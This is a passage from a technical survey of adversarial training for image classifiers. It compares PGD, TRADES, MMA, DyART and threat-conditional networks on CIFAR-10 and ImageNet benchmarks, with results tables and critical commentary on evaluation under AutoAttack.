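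With some precautions, one-step training can come close to PGD training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares N-FGSM, a one-step method that adds noise before the step, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. The robust accuracies under AutoAttack were as follows.

| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
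| N-FGSM | 22.68% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 22.93% | 10.35% | 3.46% |
| Ten-step PGD | 23.78% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

AAER is an addition designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the collapse that N-FGSM suffers at 32/255. PGD training also did poorly at that radius, reaching 11.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% that a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

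### The best results so far

The best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their network has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network after training, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%. An attack adapted to that operation lowers the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second. The leaderboard's founding paper, *RobustBench*, explains that the leaderboard accepts adaptive attacks to keep defences from becoming too specialised against AutoAttack.

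In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) ranks models by AutoAttack alone, which puts MeanSparse first. He notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. On ImageNet, where the usual radius is 4/255, the top entry he lists has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%.

That ranking leaves out a much stronger ImageNet result. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. On the 5,000 test images that RobustBench uses, its accuracy was 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The robust accuracy is close to the CIFAR-10 record, so more classes do not always mean lower robust accuracy, although the radius is only half as large. On CIFAR-100, at the same radius as CIFAR-10, the best RobustBench entry has 75.22% clean accuracy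 and 42.67% robust accuracy.

### Where the gains came from

Some CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench separate the effects of data and network size, because RobustBench lists the network and any extra training data for each entry. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained the same kind of network with and without extra images, and RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 65.87% with them and 57.14% without. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) trained three networks of increasing size on 100 million synthetic images, and their robust accuracies were 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%.

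The contribution of the objective is harder to isolate. Without extra data, a WideResNet-34-10 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% with the method of Mądry and colleagues and 53.08% with TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, weighted by β, for how much an attacker can change the network's output. Much of this nine-point gain may come from stopping training at the right time. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) kept PGD training but stopped before robust overfitting set in, and has an entry at 53.42% with a somewhat larger network.

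Bartoldson and colleagues studied data and size together. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, using the TRADES loss throughout. They then fitted the test loss with formulas such as

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D. (This β is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the weight in TRADES.) Better synthetic images lower both B and E. With good images, the formula recommends increasing N and D at about the same rate as the computing budget grows.

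By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it saw. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using more images but the same amount of compute. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with the old record of 70.69%. Their best network, trained with more compute, scored another two points higher.

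Wang and colleagues found a similar interaction on ImageNet. In the table, "base", "large" and "huge" are sizes of one network design, the vision transformer, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Main training data | Operations (× 10¹⁹) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.3 million images | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | 1.3 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
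| Huge | 1.3 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large, longer training | 13 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge, longer training | 13 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| Huge, much longer training | 1.3 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On the small dataset, going from the large network to the huge one more than tripled the computation but raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points. On the 13 million images, the same change raised it by 2.2 points. More varied data also helped without longer training, as the two large networks with equal computation show.

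### What it costs

The record network of Bartoldson and colleagues took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, a large number for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. Even with unlimited data, getting close to this limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. Forecasts so far beyond the data are uncertain, but they suggest that more computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

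*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) notes that current methods for ImageNet save computation by using only one to three PGD steps, and reports that going from one to two steps had only a marginal effect on its results. Wang and colleagues trained mostly on small images, usually with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with three-step PGD. In their tests, this matched the robust accuracy of using three steps from the start, with half the computation. When the final phase also used a one-step attack, robust accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.6%. Their billion-parameter network still took about twelve times as much computation as the previous best.

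Attacking fewer images also reduces training time. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked a quarter of each CIFAR-10 batch, favouring images with a small logit margin. Robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 40.25%, against 38.02% when they attacked every image and 30.23% when they picked the quarter at random. Training took 199 minutes, 22% less than the 256 minutes needed to attack every image. The comparison would be more convincing with a stronger baseline, since ten-step PGD training of a similar small network has reached 46.95% under AutoAttack, a harder test.

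### A 2026 attempt to improve the update

In *ExGrad*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) kept the attack radius fixed and changed how the learner updates the weights. Because a step that lowers the loss does not necessarily raise the logit margins of the attacked images, ExGrad measures the step's effect on these margins before each update.

For every batch, ExGrad computes three gradients with respect to the weights, one on the clean images, one on the attacked images, and one on the attacked images after shifting the weights slightly in a harmful direction, a technique called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). It takes a small trial step along each gradient, records how the margins change, and undoes the step. It then chooses three coefficients for combining the gradients, giving priority to images with small or negative margins. The coefficients must add to 1, and their ℓ2 norm may not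 exceed a limit R, which is separate from the attack radius.

The method allows negative coefficients, and the clean gradient's coefficient was soon negative in nearly every batch. With R = 1, it can be no lower than −1/3. It averaged −0.326 at the checkpoints that Ye and colleagues selected, so the method subtracted almost as much of the clean gradient as it could. The combined update usually still pointed partly in the clean gradient's direction, because the other two gradients also point partly that way.

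The baselines were PGD training, TRADES and AWP, all trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The CIFAR-10 results below are averages of three runs with a small network at 8/255.

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
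| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, R = 1 | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

Raising R from 0.8 to 1.2 improves accuracy under PGD by almost three points but lowers it under AutoAttack by more than one. ExGrad selects updates by their effect on PGD examples, so the network becomes better at resisting PGD than attacks in general, which is a mild form of the problem with one-step training. At R = 0.8, the gain over AWP under AutoAttack is only 0.18 points, smaller than the variation between runs.

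The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-100, where ExGrad with R = 0.8 reached 57.80% clean accuracy and 27.53% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 53.96% and 25.78% for AWP. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ExGrad's accuracy was 0.55 points higher than that of plain PGD training under AutoAttack but 2.3 points lower on clean images. Ye and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which somewhat inflates all the absolute figures. ExGrad also took 1.45 times as long per epoch as AWP, and AWP did not get extra training time to match.

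### The gap between clean and robust accuracy

The gap between clean and robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that some perturbation within the radius causes it to misclassify. The network that holds the CIFAR-10 record misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack, and another 1,997 only after AutoAttack perturbs them. The gap does not measure how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which requires a comparison with ordinary networks.

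Bunzel compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100. These are rough estimates, because about half the matches use a related architecture and the training recipes differ. Bunzel also found that no model on the ImageNet leaderboard matched the median ordinary classifier's accuracy of 82.6%. The network of Wang and colleagues exceeds that median, with 83.9%, but the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91.0%.

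Within one method, improving robust accuracy can reduce clean accuracy. In the TRADES experiments of Ye and colleagues, raising β from 3 to 9 lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.4 points. Across methods and budgets, both can rise together, as they did between the CIFAR-10 network of 2017 and the current record, and in almost every step up in scale on ImageNet. A large part of the gap therefore reflects limited data, network size and training rather than the worst-case objective itself. These results cannot show whether maximising distance would have done better, because they include no distance-trained network of comparable scale.

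Part of the gap may come from the perturbation set. Three members of Bartoldson's team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record network misclassified. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the image no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the human participants chose the same wrong class as the network. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit for networks.

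Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The higher figure may be an overestimate, because the ball around a discarded image could also contain a valid perturbation that fools the network. The study is also small, and its participants were not independent. Still, it is direct evidence against the assumption that the true label stays the same throughout S, even at the standard radius of 8/255.

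## Experiments that maximise distance or vary the radius

Ding and colleagues designed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which gives each image its own radius, equal to the image's current distance from the nearest misclassified point. In early tests on CIFAR-10, MMA seemed to do slightly better than fixed-radius training, but it did worse under later attacks. Other researchers have since estimated the distance in different ways or trained one network on many radii.

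### How MMA training works

The algorithm stores an estimated distance to the nearest error for every training image and initialises each estimate to a small value. Each training step has five parts.

1. The network classifies a batch of images, and the algorithm separates the correct answers from the wrong ones.
2. For each correctly classified image, PGD searches for a harmful perturbation of the stored size. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps.
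3. Bisection lengthens or shortens this perturbation, without changing its direction, until it just reaches the decision boundary.
4. The algorithm stores the new length. If it is below the cap d_max, the image at the boundary joins the training batch.
5. The learner updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy. Misclassified images count with weight 1, correctly classified images with weight 1/3, and the images at the boundary with weight 2/3.

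Suppose an image has a stored distance of 6/255 and the cap is 32/255. If the perturbation that PGD finds at 6/255 fools the network, bisection tries half its length, then three quarters if half does not fool the network. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original length. If the perturbation does not fool the network, bisection searches longer versions of it, up to 1.05 times the cap. If this search finds no error, the image counts as far enough from the boundary, and the update uses only its unaltered version.

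Bisection is precise only along the direction that PGD chose, so it misses any closer error in another direction.

### Why the clean loss is needed

Ding and colleagues later added the loss on correctly classified, unaltered images to their method. They found that without this term, the loss was almost flat around many images. PGD then had little slope to follow and became worse at finding the nearest error, which made training worse.

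A network trained with a cap of 32/255 and no clean loss had 53.70% accuracy at 8/255 when PGD attacked it directly. Adding perturbations computed on other networks lowered this to 46.31%. An attacker with full access to a network should not need perturbations from other networks, so the gap of 7.39 points means that direct PGD missed many errors. With the clean loss, the gap was 3.02 points.

Oddly, training more on clean images lowered clean accuracy, from 86.11% to 84.36%. Ding and colleagues explain that a steeper loss helps PGD find stronger attacks during training, which shifts the emphasis towards robustness. Average robust accuracy over eight radii rose only modestly, from 21.14% to 22.51%, and from 21.55% to 22.11% when they repeated the training with a different random seed. With the second seed, robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255 fell from 47.12% without the clean loss to 45.95%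 with it.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Ding and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-4 networks with MMA and with PGD at fixed radii, and tested them alongside a published TRADES network. They ran 320 PGD attacks for each test image, 10 computed on the network being tested and 310 on the other networks in the comparison. They counted a network as robust on an image only if all 320 attacks failed.

The last column of the table estimates the average distance capped at 32/255, using the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius. Its unit is 1/255.

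| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Capped distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% | 8.1 |
| Fixed 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% | 8.8 |
| Fixed 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% | 3.2 |
| Growing to 24/255 | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 9.66% | 8.3 |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% | 7.9 |
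| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% | 8.9 |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% | 9.3 |

Training at a fixed radius of 24/255 collapsed. The network scored about 10% at every radius, the same as a classifier that always gives one answer. Increasing the radius linearly from zero over the first 50 epochs prevented the collapse. This also worked at 32/255, with 38.80% clean accuracy. These results fit the theorem that training at a radius larger than an image's distance need not increase that distance.

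On MNIST with ℓ∞ attacks, gradually growing the radius on a single schedule for all images did at least as well as MMA. Growing it to 0.45 gave 93.29% accuracy against attacks of radius 0.3 and 87.28% at 0.4, compared with 92.59% and 85.24% for MMA with a cap of 0.45. Training at a fixed radius of 0.45 collapsed to 11.35%.

MMA was much less sensitive to its cap than PGD training was to its radius. Raising the cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points, while doubling PGD's fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16.3. A cap that no image can reach does little harm, because MMA trains each image at its current boundary rather than at the cap. This is useful to a defender who does not know which radius is realistic.

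Several fixed-radius networks can also cover many attack sizes by voting. Ding and colleagues combined networks whose training radii had grown to different final values. Averaged over clean images and the eight radii, the group's accuracy was 29.52%, almost the same as the 29.39% of MMA with a cap of 32/255. But the group's clean accuracy was only 76.73%, and it needed several times as much computation. Ding and colleagues also warn that their attacks on groups of networks may have been too weak.

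TRADES did better than MMA at perturbation sizes up to 12/255 and slightly worse from 16/255 upwards. It also had the larger capped distance, although its training objective does not include distance. TRADES had the advantage of a deeper network that was two and a half times as wide. Ding and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since TRADES changes the loss and MMA changes the radius.

### Images that stay close to the boundary

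Average accuracy does not show which images a method protects. In a separate experiment with ℓ2 attacks, Ding and colleagues estimated the distance from each of 500 random training images to the decision boundary after every epoch. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary with PGD at a fixed radius of 2.5, compared with 20.4% with MMA at a cap of 3. They conclude that fixed-radius training leaves difficult images close to the boundary while pushing easy ones even farther away.

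Many of these images were probably misclassified without any attack, which makes their distance zero. The two networks mislabelled 34.8% and 17.9% of clean test images, close to the shares of training images near the boundary. The comparison also uses a very large fixed radius. A smaller radius removes most of the difference, judging by the distances on 1,000 test images.

| Training (ℓ2) | Clean | Average distance | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
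|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 1.62 |
| Fixed 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 2.10 |
| MMA, cap 2 | 84.2% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| MMA, cap 3 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 1.73 |

PGD training at 2.5 achieved the highest average distance even though it left at least a quarter of the images with no protection. The easy images made up for them in the average, just as two very robust inputs made up for two weak ones in the earlier comparison of classifiers A and B. MMA with a cap of 2 is nearly indistinguishable from fixed training at 1.0. Its advantage here is again that a poorly chosen setting does less harm.

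MMA did better on MNIST with ℓ2 attacks. With a cap of 6, it reached an average distance of 2.76 and 97.7% clean accuracy, compared with 2.53 and 91.8% for PGD training at a fixed radius of 4.

### MMA under stronger attacks

Ding and colleagues checked their ℓ∞ networks on 100 test images with a gradient-free attack, which found no errors that PGD had missed. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later introduced AutoAttack and used it to retest published defences, including MMA with a cap of 32/255. On the MMA network, AutoAttack found many errors that PGD had missed.

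| Attack at 8/255 | MMA | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks by Ding and colleagues | 47.18% | 44.68% |
| Improved PGD on cross-entropy | 50.12% | 44.75% |
| Improved PGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | 41.74% | 44.28% |
| Full AutoAttack | 41.44% | 44.04% |

MMA lost 5.74 points and fell behind the fixed-radius network from 2017, whose score barely changed. TRADES scored 53.08% at the almost identical radius of 0.031.

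Most of the difference came from attacking one wrong class at a time. Robey and colleagues argue that an attack on cross-entropy can raise the loss without causing an error, and this seems to have happened more often on the MMA network. The search used in MMA training also did not target each wrong class separately, so it may have missed nearby errors, but Croce and Hein did not test this explanation.

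The results in other settings held up better. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 66.09% for MMA, against the 66.18% Ding and colleagues had reported. However, two defences that trained at a fixed radius scored 67.68% and 69.24% in the same evaluation. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, MMA reached 91.40%, compared with 88.50% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

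Networks of different sizes complicate these comparisons. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) retrained several defences, including their own method, DyART, on the same larger network (WideResNet-28-10) and tested them with AutoAttack. They tuned every method for the best robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Method | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
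|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 26.45% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

MMA scored lower than PGD training at every radius, including 16/255, where training each image at its own distance should have helped most. Xu and colleagues had a stake in their own method doing well, and tuning for a single radius does not suit MMA, which aims to handle many. But tuning alone can't easily explain the nine-point gap at 8/255.

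Ding and colleagues recommended MMA for defenders who do not know the attack size, but that recommendation no longer holds on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks. Although MMA tolerates a poor choice of cap and did well on MNIST, neither is a reason to prefer it to PGD training at a moderate radius for larger images.

### Estimating distance from a linear approximation

Searching for the nearest error takes many passes through the network. Several methods instead apply the distance formula for linear classifiers, with the slopes of the scores at the image in place of the weights:

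estimated distance = (true-class score − other score) / ‖difference of their gradients‖∗.

For example, suppose the logit margin along one direction is 3 − 4δ + δ², which reaches zero at δ = 1. At δ = 0 the margin is 3 and the slope is −4, so the linear estimate of the distance is 0.75, which is a quarter too low. Repeating the calculation from 0.75 gives 0.975, and a third approximation gives 0.9997.

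Elsayed and colleagues (2018) used the one-step estimate and penalised every image whose estimated distance fell below a chosen minimum. The full gradient of this penalty requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025, *Does simple trump complex?*), so Elsayed and colleagues treated the estimate's denominator as a constant when updating the weights.

That shortcut lets the network lower the penalty without moving its boundary. If the network doubles all its scores, the numerator and denominator both double, and the true distance stays the same. But because the update holds the denominator constant, it counts the change as a doubling of the distance.

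Deep Defense, which Yan and colleagues also published in 2018, repeats the linear approximation until the predicted class changes. This usually takes one to three rounds on small images and three to six on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) stress that Deep Defense differentiates through the whole calculation, including the slopes, which avoids the scaling problem. Deep Defense pushes correctly classified images away from the boundary and pulls misclassified ones towards it, so that they may cross to the correct side.

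Yan and colleagues also found a weakness in averaging these distances. For a linear classifier on two separable classes of equal size, the simplest form of Deep Defense's penalty leads to weights that point from the mean of one class to the mean of the other. Every image then influences the weights equally, however far it is from the boundary.

For instance, suppose one class contains the points (1, 0) and (1, 10), and the other contains their negatives, (−1, 0) and (−1, −10). A vertical boundary through the origin gives every point an ℓ2 distance of 1. Weights proportional to (1, 5) maximise the average distance, raising it to 5.1, but they reduce the smallest distance to 0.2 because the two far points contribute most to the average.

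Adversarial Margin Maximization, the successor to Deep Defense, gives more weight to small distances. Ideally only the image closest to the boundary would count, but most training examples would then contribute no gradient. Unlike Deep Defense, Yan and colleagues designed it mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary new images, for which theory favours making the smallest distance large. Better results on clean images are not evidence of resistance to attack. Ding and colleagues wrote that methods based on a linear approximation had not yet achieved strong robustness.

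### DyART and conflicting updates

Xu and colleagues first applied one step of ordinary adversarial training, a PGD update at 8/255, to two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks and calculated whether each image's distance to the decision boundary was rising or falling. Among correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, the distance was falling for 28.8% in one network and 29.4% in the other, even though the update used those same images.

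An update lowers the average loss of a batch, so it can help some images at the expense of others. DyART (Dynamics-Aware Robust Training) tries to favour the most vulnerable. After ten epochs of ordinary training, it searches for the nearest boundary point of each correctly classified image in 20 steps. It adds the following cost to the ordinary loss for every image with a distance R below a cutoff:

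cost = exp(−αR)/α.

The penalty falls as the distance grows, fastest when the distance is small. The update lowers M at the nearest boundary point with weight exp(−αR)/‖m‖∗, where m is the gradient of M with respect to the input. The factor 1/‖m‖∗ comes from the exact gradient of the distance, and MMA leaves it out. Xu and colleagues also prove that the formula applies to ℓ∞, which Ding and colleagues' derivation does not cover because it assumes smoothness.

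To save computation, DyART replaces the highest wrong-class score with a smooth combination of all the wrong-class scores, much as MMA does. Each search step then takes the same amount of computation whatever the number of classes. DyART's smoothing is sharper than MMA's, which keeps the approximate boundary closer to the true one. For ten classes, the logit margin on the approximate boundary is at most 0.44, compared with 2.2 for MMA.

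In the network with ordinary training, the boundary was moving closer to 15.3% of the images within 4/255 of it under DyART, compared with 29.2% under PGD training. The exponential cost may not explain much of this difference, because with the CIFAR-10 settings of α = 3 and a cutoff of 16/255, an image on the boundary gets only 1.2 times the exponential weight of one at the cutoff. The exact gradient factor, or training each image at its own boundary, may matter more.

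On the larger network, DyART beat PGD training in robust accuracy by 1.5 points at 8/255 and 4.7 points at 16/255, with the same clean accuracy. It led TRADES by only 0.4 points at 8/255 and trailed it at the two largest radii. On the Tiny-ImageNet image dataset, DyART had the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy at every radius. At 8/255, its robust accuracy was 18.02%, compared with 16.46% for PGD training.

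Two other methods kept the radius fixed but gave vulnerable images more weight. GAIRAT measures vulnerability by how many PGD steps an attack needs, and MAIL by the logit margin. At 8/255, GAIRAT scored 38.16% and MAIL 50.14%. Both scored lower than PGD training with equal weights, which suggests that using a poor proxy for distance can be worse than ignoring distance.

With extra synthetic images, DyART reached 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. The record-holding fixed-radius model has almost the same clean accuracy but 73.71% robust accuracy, with a larger network and far more computation. Nobody has yet trained DyART at that scale, so these results do not show which objective is better.

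### Which parts of the distance methods matter

Brooks and colleagues tried to find out why DyART works by adding its parts to the simpler method of Elsayed and colleagues. They used a smaller network, VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255. For each method, the table shows the network with the best accuracy under the improved PGD attack.

| Method | Clean | Improved PGD on cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
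|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Linearised distance | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first and exponential cost | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With a search for the nearest boundary point | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With that search and a smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

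The linearised method with an exponential cost performs far better than DyART against the PGD attack, but its accuracy falls to almost nothing under AutoAttack. The method evidently made cross-entropy gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors.

Brooks and colleagues conclude that a period of ordinary training and the exponential cost both improve robustness, and that a more accurate distance estimate does not necessarily help. These conclusions depend on the PGD results. Under AutoAttack, none of the additions to the linearised method produced meaningful robustness, so the experiment cannot be used to rank them.

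Their other conclusion, that accurate gradients of the distance matter most, has better support. DyART is the only method in the comparison that uses them, and only DyART stayed robust under AutoAttack. The scaling problem in the method of Elsayed and colleagues also suggests why accurate gradients would matter. But they are not sufficient, since a second DyART network, which Brooks and colleagues selected for its clean accuracy of 84.89%, had only 0.01% accuracy under AutoAttack. The study also has no PGD-trained VGG-16 for comparison, so it is unclear whether 33.24% is a good result for a network of this size.

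Croce and Hein found a similar discrepancy in a 2019 method by Atzmon and colleagues, which pushes away a point on the decision boundary that may not be the nearest to the input. Its accuracy at radius 0.031 was 79.67% under an improved version of PGD using cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under AutoAttack.

### Training one network on many radii

A defender can also keep the worst-case loss and draw a new radius for each training example. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, state this objective as

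minimise over θ: E over inputs and ε [ max of L(θ, ε, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where the radius ε comes from a distribution that the defender chooses. If the loss were 0–1, the classifier ignored ε, and all radii from 0 to d_max were equally likely, this would be the same as maximising the average capped distance.

The Threat Conditional Network (TCN) of Hou and Liu takes the radius ε as a second input. Sine and cosine functions turn ε into a longer list of numbers, from which a small additional network computes a scale and a shift to apply to each channel (a group of related values inside the main network). In a ResNet-18, this adds 4.6% to the number of parameters and less than 0.1% to the computation per image.

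Hou and Liu trained on five radii (0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255) and drew zero more often than the rest. They compared TCN with PGD-trained networks that each used one of these radii. The following CIFAR-10 results are for ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% | 70.62% |
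| Fixed 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% | 69.79% |
| Random radius, ordinary network | 87.59% | 83.78% | 78.58% | 67.01% | 39.21% | 71.23% |
| TCN, input always 8/255 | 87.44% | 83.73% | 79.58% | 69.80% | 45.16% | 73.14% |
| TCN, input equal to attack radius | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% | 74.66% |

Random radii alone raised the average only 0.6 points above that of the best fixed-radius network. TCN gained more, but its best average requires someone to enter the correct attack radius for each test, including zero for clean images. A defender rarely knows this radius. If the defender enters zero and the attack has radius 8/255, accuracy drops to 11.68%.

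Always entering 8/255 as the radius is a realistic alternative. TCN then behaves as a single classifier with 87.44% clean accuracy, so it cannot achieve both 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% robust accuracy. Hou and Liu acknowledge that TCN needs the radius as an input and leave ways of estimating it, such as detecting attacks, to future work.

When testing TCN at a radius not used in training, Hou and Liu gave it the next larger training radius as input. At 6/255, its accuracy under PGD was 57.63%, compared with 54.47% for a network trained with PGD at 8/255. This suggests that a few training radii can cover the values in between, although the method again assumes that the defender knows roughly how large the attack is.

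The results for TCN are less favourable under AutoAttack. Hou and Liu's detailed results contradict their claim that TCN matches or surpasses the best fixed-radius network at every test radius under all their attacks.

| Network and training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, fixed 4/255 | 88.51% | 80.64% | 74.22% | 56.07% | 26.78% | 65.24% |
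| ResNet-18, fixed 8/255 | 84.07% | 74.32% | 68.10% | 56.97% | 31.29% | 62.95% |
| ResNet-18, TCN | 93.85% | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% | 66.39% |
| WideResNet-28-10, fixed 4/255 | 90.91% | 84.95% | 79.14% | 63.09% | 31.49% | 69.92% |
| WideResNet-28-10, fixed 8/255 | 86.40% | 80.94% | 75.03% | 60.88% | 37.51% | 68.15% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TCN | 94.56% | 86.36% | 76.03% | 52.76% | 24.47% | 66.84% |

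At 8/255, TCN is 6 points below fixed-radius training on the smaller network and 13 points below it on the larger one. On the larger network, ordinary PGD training at 4/255 also has a better average than TCN, even though it uses no information about the attack. The fixed-radius networks are weak by current standards. Ye, Zhou and colleagues reached 49.12% under AutoAttack at 8/255 with plain PGD training of a small network, compared with 31.29% for the ResNet-18 here.

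## Experiments that train in one norm and attack in another

Nearly all the networks described so far were tested against attacks in the same norm used to train them. An attacker can use a different norm, so researchers have also attacked ℓ∞-trained networks with ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations, and vice versa. Accuracy often falls sharply, especially when the attacker makes large changes to a few pixels. Training on several norms at once recovers much of the lost accuracy, but the defender then has to choose a radius for each norm.

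### How far the usual balls overlap

The three norm balls are nested when their radii are equal, but researchers use a very different radius for each norm, and at those radii no ball contains another.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74 and an ℓ1 length of 96, far beyond the usual budgets of 0.5 and 12. Yet an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 0.5, which is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An ℓ1 budget of 12 can turn four black pixels white, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 3.5.

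If a network withstands every perturbation in one norm's ball, it is guaranteed to withstand perturbations in another norm only up to the largest ball of that norm that fits inside the first.

| The network withstands | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius | Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | Guaranteed ℓ1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 up to 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 up to 12 | 1/255 | 0.22 | 12 |

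Perfect ℓ∞ robustness at 8/255 therefore guarantees robustness up to only a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 radius and less than a three-hundredth of the usual ℓ1 radius. Any robustness beyond that depends on what the network learns, so measuring it requires experiments.

### Sparse and dense perturbations

Liang and colleagues measured how an attack's norm affects its perturbations by dividing each perturbation's ℓ1 length by its ℓ2 length. This ratio is 1 if a single value changes and rises to √n (about 55 for CIFAR-10) if all n values change equally. They attacked 500 photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using a network without adversarial training so that every attack would succeed. The ratio was lowest for ℓ1 attacks, higher for ℓ2 and highest for ℓ∞. An ℓ1 attack concentrates on a few values, an ℓ2 attack changes many values very unequally, and an ℓ∞ attack changes most values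 by similar amounts.

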